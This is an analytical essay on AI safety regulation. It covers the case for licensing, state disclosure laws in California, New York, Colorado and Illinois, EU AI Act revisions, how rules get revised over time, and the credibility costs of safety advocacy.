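In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licences would fail even with a good test, because malicious developers would train models without a licence. Governments could watch data centres for large training runs, but as training became cheaper they would have to watch more computers in more countries. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the cost of training an image recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, had cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most. They also thought licences would favour large firms, though an unenforceable licence would do so only if small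 firms obeyed it anyway.

A few years could be valuable because researchers could use them to improve their tests and defences. Whether a licence could provide that time depends on where the danger first appears. Criminals who use a cheap copy of an older model can ignore a licence. But if the worst danger first appears in the most capable new systems, the developers will be a handful of well-known companies with offices, bank accounts and staff that a government can reach. Carpenter and Ezell added that the companies supplying the computing power could probably detect the largest training runs even if a developer did not disclose them. They saw foreign developers as a more serious gap.

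Guha and colleagues doubted that licences would be aimed at the right target. On biological weapons, they found pointers on Wikipedia much like those students had got from chatbots in a widely reported 2023 exercise. They suggested that governments might do better to regulate poorly supervised laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials. Their comparison used 2023 chatbots, and by 2025 several companies could no longer rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons. But the recommendation, like the similar one from Bommasani's group in 2025, doesn't depend on how good the models are.

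### How much was known when drug licensing began

Advocates of licensing often point to drug approval, so it matters how good the science of drug testing was when approval began. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the American system took most of a century to develop. A 1902 law set up something like a licence for the earliest vaccines. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect ordinary drugs and remove bad ones, but only once they were on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in 1938, after about 100 people died from a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent. Starting in 1962, companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

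Congress gave the FDA a say over new drugs in 1938, ten years before the first widely recognised modern randomised trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis. Approvals now rest chiefly on such trials. The early tests were crude but useful, because some dangers were easy to detect. Feeding the 1937 medicine to a few animals would have shown that it was poisonous.

This history gives some support to people who want an AI licence before the tests are good. Carpenter and Ezell also explain how a veto can improve the tests. A company that needs approval does more testing than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely. It also has a reason to behave well, since it will need approval for its next product. In the model, a licence might raise s, the chance of learning whether the rule is good.

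The comparison with drugs is also weaker because drug regulators could count and correct their mistakes. A poisonous drug harms patients one at a time, and doctors recognise liver damage when they see it. Carpenter and Ezell thought the biggest obstacle to approving AI models in the same way was probably that catastrophic risk has no such established signs. They concluded that the conditions for this kind of approval might not yet exist, but left open that they could develop.

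### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to disclose safety information. A large developer must publish a plan explaining how it assesses and reduces the risk of its models causing a catastrophe, and how it protects them from theft. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report with a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

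SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own plan. If a company has promised to hold back any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, it breaks the law by releasing one. But the company writes the promise itself and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York came closer to banning dangerous releases. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers then repealed that text and replaced it with the version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which mainly requires developers to publish and report information, much like California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's financial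 regulator will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the earlier text, a court would have had to decide, probably after the event, whether a risk had been unreasonable, which would have required much of the same knowledge as deciding whether to grant a licence.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. How much an auditor needs to know depends on what the auditor has to establish. An accountant can learn to check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, but certifying that a model is safe is as hard as a licensing official's job.

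A bipartisan federal bill described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* would also rely on auditors. Developers would publish safety reports before release and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that now tests models by agreement with companies. The office would license the auditors, so the government would have to assess auditors' competence but not each model. Industry groups objected to the audits and to the data developers would have to share. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a federal draft that would give the same office a formal role, and notes that less than three months earlier the White House had told Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules.

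### From incident reports to bans

The table arranges the rules roughly by how much someone must know before adopting them.

| Rule | What someone has to know | Adopted or proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What counts as a serious incident | California, New York |
| Published safety plans | Which subjects a plan should cover | California, New York |
| Audits | What an auditor can reliably check | Illinois, the federal bill |
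| Development licence | Which precautions matter during training | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Power to halt a release | When the evidence against one model is strong enough | Leadership Now Project |
| Release licence | How to test every covered model in advance, with few errors | Blumenthal and Hawley, Center for AI Policy |
| Ban | That a whole class of models does more harm than good | A few safety advocates |

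The ban fits the order least well. In one respect it requires less knowledge than a licence, because it doesn't need a test for individual models. But it also blocks every safe model in the class, so its supporters have to be much surer of the danger.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, had called for government authority to stop the release of catastrophically risky models, along with incident reporting and liability rules. They also reported that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. As they describe the proposals, neither includes a licence.

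A halting power and a licence differ most when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. A licence requires the developer to show that the model is safe, so it stays unreleased, whereas officials with a halting power usually have to show that it is dangerous, so it is released. People who expect catastrophe will therefore prefer the licence, and people who expect most alarms to be false will prefer the halting power. A halting power also needs disclosure rules, because officials can do little with it if they learn about a model on the day of its release.

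### Whether light rules can lead to better ones

Someone who fears a catastrophe can fairly object that the state laws leave the main danger unchanged. A company could publish a vague plan, test its model, truthfully report worrying results, and release the model anyway without breaking the reporting rules. Publicity, lawsuits and customers might deter it, but it may go ahead if it believes a rival is about to release something similar.

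The usual answer is that light rules produce the evidence a licence would need. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends incident reports and outside audits partly because they let the government learn about risks and check companies' claims without a much larger staff. Carpenter and Ezell thought lessons from lighter rules could inform stricter ones, as happened with drug regulation after 1906.

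If a model passed its company's safety tests and was then involved in a serious cyberattack, the tests missed something. An agency could begin to count such misses by matching incident reports to earlier test results, which would give a rough version of the missing 90% figure, at least for common harms. Drug regulators do something similar when they approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, which they can see much sooner than longer survival. But the matching works only if companies describe their tests in comparable ways, and California lets each company write its plan in its own terms. Advocates who see disclosure as a step towards licensing could usefully lobby for a common format.

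Guha and colleagues also suggested trying the system before passing a full licensing law, in a *regulatory sandbox*, where companies test products under an official's supervision. The agency could record which models it would have refused but let the companies decide whether to release them. After a few years, it could compare its decisions with what happened to see whether its refusals would have been justified.

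This assumes that smaller harms come first and resemble the larger ones. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledged that the most severe risks may be hard to escape if they materialise, and may call for stricter regulation from the start. Congress had 32 years to see the weaknesses of the 1906 law before it required review of new drugs. Advocates who expect dangerous AI within a few years can still support the light rules, but they have less reason to wait for the results before asking for a power to halt releases.

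## Whether laws get revised as knowledge grows

Plans to start with disclosure and add stricter rules later assume that legislators will revisit a law after passing it. In the two-period model, much depended on r, the chance that legislators who know a rule is bad will fix it. The model left out the danger that they will change rules for other reasons. Since 2023, governments have changed several AI rules quickly, but seldom because anyone had learned how well they worked.

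### How a bad rule stays in force

A 1986 American electronic privacy law let police obtain emails without a warrant once a company had stored them for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, and few people left mail on a server that long. By the 2010s people kept years of email online, and in April 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant. In the Senate, the bill's sponsors put off a committee vote after a colleague tried to add new surveillance powers for the FBI, and the full Senate never took up the bill.

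This is the most common form of lock-in. An amendment needs committee time, floor time in two chambers and a signature, and it competes with budgets and crises. It also reopens the rest of the law, so people who want to fix one clause may leave it alone for fear of losing others.

Companies that have paid to comply with a rule they once opposed can come to defend it. In 2018, American power companies said they had spent more than $18 billion to meet a limit on mercury pollution and asked the government to keep it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, speculated that firms want stable rules even more than sound ones. An AI developer that had built its safety department around one testing method might feel the same way, and so might the auditors who sold the test.

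Copying makes change harder as well, as with the 10^26 FLOP threshold that several American laws and bills now share.

When states have different AI laws, people can compare them, and a state with a poor law can adopt another state's. A federal law that preempts stricter state laws ends that comparison, and any mistake in it stays until Congress finds time to correct it. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties for AI developers in three areas, though one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

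### Three AI rules that changed

President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it, as any president can, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had already promised the repeal in July 2024, less than nine months after the order began, so the decision can't have depended much on how well the companies' reports to the government worked. The reporting duties ended, but the government's AI testing institute continued under a new name.

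Colorado's 2024 AI Act is a better test, because it was a statute. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those using the systems had to run risk management programmes and assess the effects every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, warning in a letter quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024) that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that he also asked legislators to amend the law to match evidence-based recommendations, unless the federal government stepped in first.

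The duties were due to begin in February 2026, but legislators delayed them until June (StateScoop, 2026). A December 2025 executive order called the law excessive (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026). xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general then jointly asked the court to pause the case because a new law might be coming.

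On 27 April a magistrate judge stopped Colorado from enforcing its old AI law, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) describes. But no court had decided whether the law was constitutional. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

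The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the yearly assessments. Companies mainly have to tell people when software materially influences such a decision, explain a bad outcome, correct wrong data and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The law is broader in one respect, because it also covers simple automated checks that most people wouldn't call AI.

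Federal pressure probably sped up Colorado's rewrite, but it wasn't the only cause. Polis had doubts about the law from the start, and he convened a working group in the autumn of 2025, before the December order. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also lists the EU's agreement to delay its own rules as a cause, but that agreement came in May 2026, after the working group had delivered its draft.

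The group produced a compromise bill. PYMNTS quoted a trade union leader who was "cautiously optimistic" and the head of the state chamber of commerce, who thought the bill was balanced. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that it removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The bill's chief sponsor, who had also sponsored the 2024 law, told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

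No company ever had to carry out a yearly assessment, so the people involved couldn't have learned whether the assessments reduced discrimination, though they may have learned a good deal about what companies could manage.

In Europe, the revision came more from experience. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI built into products such as lifts. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It moved the two start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

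The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the official reasons. The technical standards that would explain how companies should comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. These delays are evidence about whether anyone was ready to apply the duties, not whether the duties would protect people. The lawmakers also cited the aim of promoting AI innovation, which industry had pressed for.

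Legislators used the same law to ban AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban, which applies from December 2026, was a response to a harm that had spread since 2024 through "nudification" apps. This is the clearest case so far of legislators strengthening an AI law because of something that happened after they passed it.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes, is nearly right that nothing already in force was rolled back. The exception is companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

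### Easy repeal compared with lock-in

These cases suggest that lock-in is a smaller danger for young AI rules than people feared in 2023. But they are a poor test of it, because most of what makes a rule hard to change takes time to develop. Colorado's companies had no compliance departments to protect, since the law's duties had never taken effect. A law that has been in force for ten years might be much harder to change.

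Easy repeal has its own drawback, which the two-period model can quantify. Suppose legislators repeal the rule for political reasons after the first period with probability q, whether it is good or bad. With the earlier numbers, acting now is then worth 3r × (1 − q). If legislators always fix rules that they know to be bad (r = 1), a 50% chance of political repeal cuts the value of acting from 3.0 to 1.5, which equals the value of waiting. If only good rules face political repeal, acting is worth 3r − 6q, and a 25% chance of repeal has the same effect when r = 1.

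Good rules may well be more likely to be repealed, because companies have much more reason to fight a duty that makes them delay a product than one that changes nothing. Over time, this could leave a set of laws that survive because they require little.

Whether it is worse to be stuck with a bad rule or to lose a good one depends on what a bad rule does. If it only wastes money, as Green-Lowe expects, being stuck with it does much less harm than losing a good rule that would have prevented a catastrophe. If a bad rule can itself make a catastrophe more likely, then a legislature that struggles to correct mistakes is at least as dangerous as one that changes laws too readily. Colorado's quick vote should somewhat reassure people who fear licensing for that reason, but not people who wanted binding safety duties.

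### Writing revision into a law

Drafters can write provisions for revision into a law rather than rely on a future legislature to pay attention. The main provisions differ in who has to act and what happens if nobody does.

| Device | Who must act | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to amend (EU compute threshold) | European Commission | Better algorithms or hardware | The number stays at 10^25 |
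| Standards office (Center for AI Policy bill) | A dedicated federal office | Changes in AI technology | The old threshold stays |
| Review duty (EU yearly check) | Commission, then Parliament and Council | The Commission's assessment | The law stays as it is |
| Expiry date | Legislature | Whatever it chooses to consider | The rule ends |
| Expiring concession (Colorado) | Legislature | Whatever it chooses to consider | The rule gets stricter |
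| Capability trigger (EU designation) | Commission | A model's abilities or impact | The model keeps the lighter duties |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the text of the AI Act as it stood in July 2026, the Commission "shall" amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. Better algorithms and more efficient hardware are listed as examples of what to consider. The Commission amends the figure by a *delegated act*, which changes details of an EU law without a new vote on the whole law.

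*Article 97* requires the Commission to consult experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, can each block the act in the months after receiving it. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold "when necessary", but the Commission judges when that is and has no deadline. The threshold hasn't changed since the Act took effect in August 2024, although the Commission has used guidelines to adjust what counts towards it.

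*Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, neither of which includes the compute threshold. A wider evaluation is due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. Because the high-risk duties were delayed, those for hiring and credit scoring will have been in force for only eight months by then, and those for products will begin that day. The Commission will therefore have little experience to go on in its first full review of the high-risk rules.

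A review also changes nothing by itself. Its output is a report, and legislators can file a report and move on.

The Center for AI Policy's bill went further than the EU. It would have created an Office of Standards whose sole job was to follow the technology and rewrite the bill's technical thresholds. Other sections covered models that the threshold wrongly included or missed. Citizens could have asked the agency to act on a new danger, and the agency would have had to answer. The office would have been harder to distract than a commission with hundreds of jobs. But Congress would still have had to fund its staff every year, and a Congress that had lost interest could have cut that funding without repealing the law.

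A law with an expiry date ends unless legislators vote to renew it. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An expiry date would limit how long an outdated AI law stayed in force, which should reassure people who worry about lock-in. But the law's supporters would have to win the vote again, perhaps against a much richer industry.

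A law can also be written to become stricter unless the legislature acts. Colorado's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the company acted knowingly or has done it before. That grace period ends on 1 January 2030 unless the legislature extends it. A drafter could treat a compute threshold similarly, for example by having it drop on a fixed date unless the agency publishes its reasons for keeping it.

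In a 2019 paper on adaptive regulation, Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University distinguished between discretionary and automatic adaptation. In discretionary adaptation, officials look at the evidence and decide. In automatic adaptation, the rule follows a formula set in advance, as tax brackets do when they rise with inflation. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run, which Kumar and Manning tried out, would be automatic. A formula keeps working when officials are busy or hostile, but it can respond only to changes its drafters foresaw. A formula based on training runs would have missed the shift towards computing done after pre-training.

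A capability trigger bases legal duties on what a model can do. Under the EU's version, the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. This depends on someone noticing the dangerous model first, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the Commission as short of resources for the task.

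The new European ban on abusive image generators becomes stricter as safeguards improve, without a new vote. A developer whose system could foreseeably make such images has to take reasonable precautions. According to the lawmakers' explanation, precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The same wording would achieve little for dangers where nobody knows which safeguards work, since the state of the art might be poor.

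### How often American agencies revised their rules

McCray and colleagues checked how many past promises to review regulation had been kept. They looked for *planned adaptation*, which requires a commitment made in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and an organised effort to gather new facts in time for that. They used a report to the American Bar Association and inquiries among lawyers and officials to identify 32 federal initiatives reputed to revise rules, most of which concerned health, safety or the environment.

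Five qualified. They were the reviews of air quality standards, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

More than half of the 32 initiatives failed the first test, which was whether they had really happened and had dealt with the substance of rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that agencies had carried out any of them. In a 2002 exercise, members of the public named 71 rules for review. The White House budget office judged 23 of them the strongest cases but had evidently dropped the project by 2004.

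Some of the remaining agencies had changed rules without gathering new information about their effects. Others had gathered that information but had not changed their rules. The federal highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but staff could not name a case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

The share among ordinary rules is surely lower than five in 32, because the sample contained only programmes that someone had already described as revising themselves. The sample was also informal, and the paper is from 2010. But it gives some support to a low r where a law merely promises a later review. On the day Polis signed the new AI law, he also signed one that requires Colorado's agencies to review all their rules every five years, which is the type of promise that McCray and colleagues had most trouble confirming.

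The air quality programme shows what a working system for revising rules requires. A 1977 law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists first summarise the research on each pollutant's health effects, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit only after that check.

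The EPA often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. It still completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others.

Regulators first limited all airborne particles because they worried about visible black smoke. When studies linked the worst effects to smaller particles, the EPA changed the limit to cover those under 10 micrometres wide and later added one for particles under 2.5. Congress gave the agency more research money than it had asked for, and scientists planned a ten-year programme around the coming reviews. By one set of estimates that McCray and colleagues cite, controlling particles accounts for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation.

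The reviews changed what regulators measured as well as how much of it they allowed. An AI law that could only raise its training-compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 would be less adaptable. To be as adaptable, it would need a way to replace training compute with a better measure. Article 51 partly provides this by letting the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators.

Aviation regulators revise rules in response to accidents rather than on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and near misses and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules itself. Congress made it independent of the transport department after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s in 1974 and critics accused officials of resisting its advice. By the time of the survey, the board had made well over 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities had adopted more than 80% of them.

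All five programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. In the cases that McCray and colleagues traced, outsiders such as Congress had imposed the arrangement, and they found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted it. Officials gave understandable reasons for their reluctance, including small budgets, the embarrassment of appearing to change their minds, and the difficulty of making companies obey a rule that might soon be dropped.

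AI safety advocates who want a rule that improves have to get the review, the independent assessors and the research money into the statute, because the agency is unlikely to ask for them afterwards. A firm review date also gives scientists and their funders a reason to study the question, so in the model it raises s, the chance that people learn whether the rule is good, as well as r.

IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference, which Wiener helped plan, that applied these ideas to the newer fields of driverless cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. None of those fields had decades of results to draw on, as air pollution did.

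### The ozone treaty

McCray and colleagues mentioned in passing that some international agreements also plan for new information, among them the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Treaties usually change slowly, because each country has to approve every change. This one has a faster route for *adjustments*, which alter the amounts and dates for chemicals that the treaty already covers. It works in four steps:

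1. At least every four years, beginning in 1990, the member countries reassess the treaty using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs.
2. A country that wants an adjustment proposes it, and the treaty's secretariat circulates the text at least six months before the members meet.
3. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
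4. The decision binds every member, including any that voted against it, normally six months after official notice.

The members used this route almost at once. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. In London in 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the members agreed to add another family of refrigerant gases, and that amendment came into force in 2019.

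The revision of the Montreal Protocol went about as well as revision can. It was easier partly because scientists could measure both the gases and the ozone, and because manufacturers had substitutes to sell and could gain from an earlier deadline. Training compute is a much cruder measure of danger, and a company with a new AI model has no similar reason to welcome a stricter rule.

The division between adjustments and amendments is still worth copying. An agency can reasonably change a number, add a test or extend a list on its own authority, but only a legislature could turn a duty to publish a safety plan into a requirement to get permission. The amending powers in the state AI laws could not create a licensing requirement, so people who see disclosure as a first step will need a second campaign.

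### Why amending powers fall short

An agency can have the power to update a rule but lack the staff to do it. The Digital Omnibus calls on the Commission to give its AI Office enough money and permanent expert staff, but "without prejudice" to the EU's budget process, so it doesn't guarantee either. *Article 112* doesn't require a formal check on whether the office has enough powers and resources until 2 August 2028.

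Rulemaking is also slow compared with AI development. An American agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer them and then defend the rule in court. If that takes two years and the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the ability will need about a ninth as much by the time the new threshold takes effect. To avoid setting a threshold that is already out of date, the agency has to base it on a forecast and defend that forecast.

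American courts have made it harder for agencies to update rules as knowledge grows. From 1984, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. Days later, it held in *Corner Post* that a company can challenge a regulation within six years of first being harmed by it, even if the regulation is much older. An AI start-up founded and first harmed in 2032 could therefore challenge a 2028 rule as late as 2038.

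In the first ruling, the Court acknowledged that Congress can still give an agency discretion, and that judges must respect this within its limits. A federal law that regulated "advanced" models and left the agency to say which ones those were would invite a lawsuit over every update. If the law instead set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and expressly allowed the agency to raise, lower or replace it, the updates would be more likely to survive in court. These decisions concern federal agencies, so they don't directly affect how California or New York updates its own rules.

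The same power can also weaken a rule, as happened when the old limit on computer exports was repeatedly raised. Even the air quality reviews depend on who is in office. In 2024 the EPA lowered the yearly limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, and in November 2025, under a new president, it asked a court to strike down the lower limit.

In Europe, the Digital Omnibus lets the Commission limit some duties on high-risk AI by delegated act where another EU product law gives equal protection. The Commission can use this power only to remove duties, though lawmakers required that the overall level of protection not fall. They also took away some of the Commission's other powers, including one to give legal force to codes of practice for AI developers.

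A drafter could let the agency tighten a rule but never relax it. Advocates who are sure of a rule may like this, but if the rule turns out to be mistaken, they will have locked the mistake into law. Requiring officials to publish the evidence for any change, after independent scientists have reviewed it, is a weaker protection but works for errors in either direction.

### Protection in the meantime

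Green-Lowe accepted that a future Congress might well be too slow to update an AI safety law, but argued that the law would still have protected people in the meantime. If a law prevented an engineered pandemic that would have killed 50 million people in 2028, it would still have saved those lives even if it was useless by 2032.

This is a strong reply to people who object only that a threshold will go out of date, because a disclosure law with an outdated threshold misses some models but still requires reports about others. It is weaker against people who expect the outdated law to do damage, for instance by giving officials false confidence.

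Green-Lowe's argument also assumes that the law takes effect. Colorado's Act gave companies 21 months to prepare, and opponents used the time to fight it. The EU scheduled its first high-risk duties to start after two years, then delayed them by 16 months. Neither set of duties has protected anyone yet. Companies need lead time to prepare and officials need it to write standards, but during that time a rule has the most opponents and its supporters have no results to point to. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its duties began about three months later. That was possible because the law requires companies to publish and follow plans that many of them already had. Advocates who rely on Green-Lowe's argument might reasonably give up some strictness in exchange for an early start.

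## What advocacy costs in credibility

Few legislators can judge for themselves whether an AI system is dangerous, so they rely on advisers they trust. An advocate who raises a false alarm, even in good faith, may not get another meeting. In the two-period model, advocates lose credibility (K) only when they campaign for a rule that turns out to be bad. Critics of early lobbying think advocates can also lose it by asking for a good rule before the danger is visible.

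### Leicht's case for waiting

Anton Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that AI safety advocates had misjudged their first *policy window*, a short period in which a law that is normally out of reach can pass. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened the window. By December 2024, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, the bill many advocates cared about most, and President Biden's executive order looked unlikely to survive. The EU had passed its AI Act but used up a lot of goodwill in the process. Leicht doubted that two years of work had made strong safety laws by 2028 much more likely.

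He wrote that early campaigns need vivid warnings. A legislator won't restrict companies' training runs over a small and abstract probability, so advocates describe a disaster. They usually hedge, but the hedges get lost in short meetings and press reports. If the disaster doesn't come, officials may ignore a later warning with better evidence. His example was the use of AI to develop pathogens. Some decision-makers came to think this danger was much more urgent than it was, and when new evidence suggested little current risk, the advocates who had stressed it lost credibility.

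Safety laws also create work before they bring benefits. Companies start filing reports at once, while a law that prevents a disaster in 2030 does not noticeably improve anyone's life in 2026.

Finally, campaigns create opponents and attach party labels to a cause. In Brussels, safety advocates mainly wanted rules for general-purpose models, but to save those rules they had to defend the whole AI Act alongside groups with other demands that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI down. The companies, investors and academics who fought the bill also got to know one another and learned which attacks worked.

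Nirit Weiss-Blatt made a blunter version of the argument in *2024*, a review of that year in Techdirt. She thought the warnings of 2023 had gone too far and caused a backlash, and she cited the AI Act and SB 1047 as cautionary tales.

Leicht, in *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, saw a similar risk in the tests that outside groups run on new models. The groups publish alarming results, and the company releases the model anyway. He argued that testers who find a present danger should demand that the company hold the model back, and that testers who find only a trend should say so, or people will later accuse them of crying wolf. He wanted each test to lead to a plain recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", so that outsiders could check afterwards who had raised a false alarm.

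His alternative was to build institutions first. Governments had set up AI safety institutes with little resistance, because an institute that only tests models and advises ministers imposes no duties on anyone. It can recruit experts and earn a reputation while the danger is still distant, and its recommendations will carry weight at the next opportunity to make policy.

The American institute's record partly supports his view. It outlasted Biden's executive order, unlike the reporting duties, but it cannot stop the release of an AI model.

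Leicht accepted that his argument weakens if AI moves from harmless to catastrophic in one jump, because advocates would then have no later window to save credibility for. He was assuming that AI would do medium-sized harm first, which would give advocates another window with better evidence. He added that people who thought the first window was the only one should have pushed harder. He has stayed sceptical of mass campaigns, and in September 2025 his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, carried an essay titled "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement".

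How much credibility an adviser should lose after an unfulfilled warning depends on what the listener heard. Suppose a senator thinks an adviser is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. The adviser gives a 10% chance of an AI-assisted biological attack within three years. The senator thinks that figure is right if the adviser is reliable, and that the true chance is 1% otherwise. After three years without an attack, the senator's confidence that the adviser is reliable should fall from 50% to about 48%. But if the senator remembers the warning as 90%, it should fall to about 9%. In this example, Leicht's worry is that the adviser says 10% and the senator hears 90%.

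### Green-Lowe's replies

Green-Lowe replied to Leicht in May 2025. He agreed that the defeat of SB 1047, a fairly minimal bill in California, a state that likes regulation, might make lawmakers elsewhere doubt the case for any safety law. But he thought any serious bill would draw opposition, and that SB 1047 had only revealed existing opponents. Meta employed 65 federal lobbyists in 2024, OpenAI 18, Alphabet 90 and Amazon 126, and bills take months to pass, so he argued that the companies would have time to notice one.

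He also thought silence damages credibility. If advocates warned of catastrophe for years without proposing a law, people would wonder whether they meant it or were trying to distract from the harms AI was already doing. If they kept quiet altogether, the public would later ask why experts who knew of a danger had waited for people to die.

Green-Lowe took the risk of being labeled partisan seriously but thought advocates could manage it. He recommended about four hours of training per person, mainly to keep them from comparing AI to global warming or COVID while at work. He also wanted sponsors from both parties on every bill and staff from both parties in every advocacy group. He later called it careless to have pushed for Biden's executive order, because an order from one president can't have sponsors from both parties. He responded to the concern that advocates lacked skill by recommending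 practice.

The 299 lobbyists show that companies would notice a bill, but not how hard they would fight it. Companies have to choose which bills are worth their effort and reputation, and they will presumably fight a licensing requirement harder than a reporting requirement. California offers a rough test, because the same governor considered two AI safety bills from the same senator a year apart.

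### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to publish and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down any model still under their control. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. Above all, developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a catastrophe, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or the creation of a biological weapon.

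Kohler and Klaus (2024) pointed out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that ordinary American liability law already expects companies to take reasonable care. They thought the bill mostly spelled out what that meant for AI. It would also have given the state more power to act against a company that refused to test its models.

The first version was stricter and less familiar. It created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and required more certainty than a reasonable care standard would. A developer who made false statements to the agency risked a perjury charge. In the summer, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding the audits and, starting in 2027, letting the division update the definition of a covered model.

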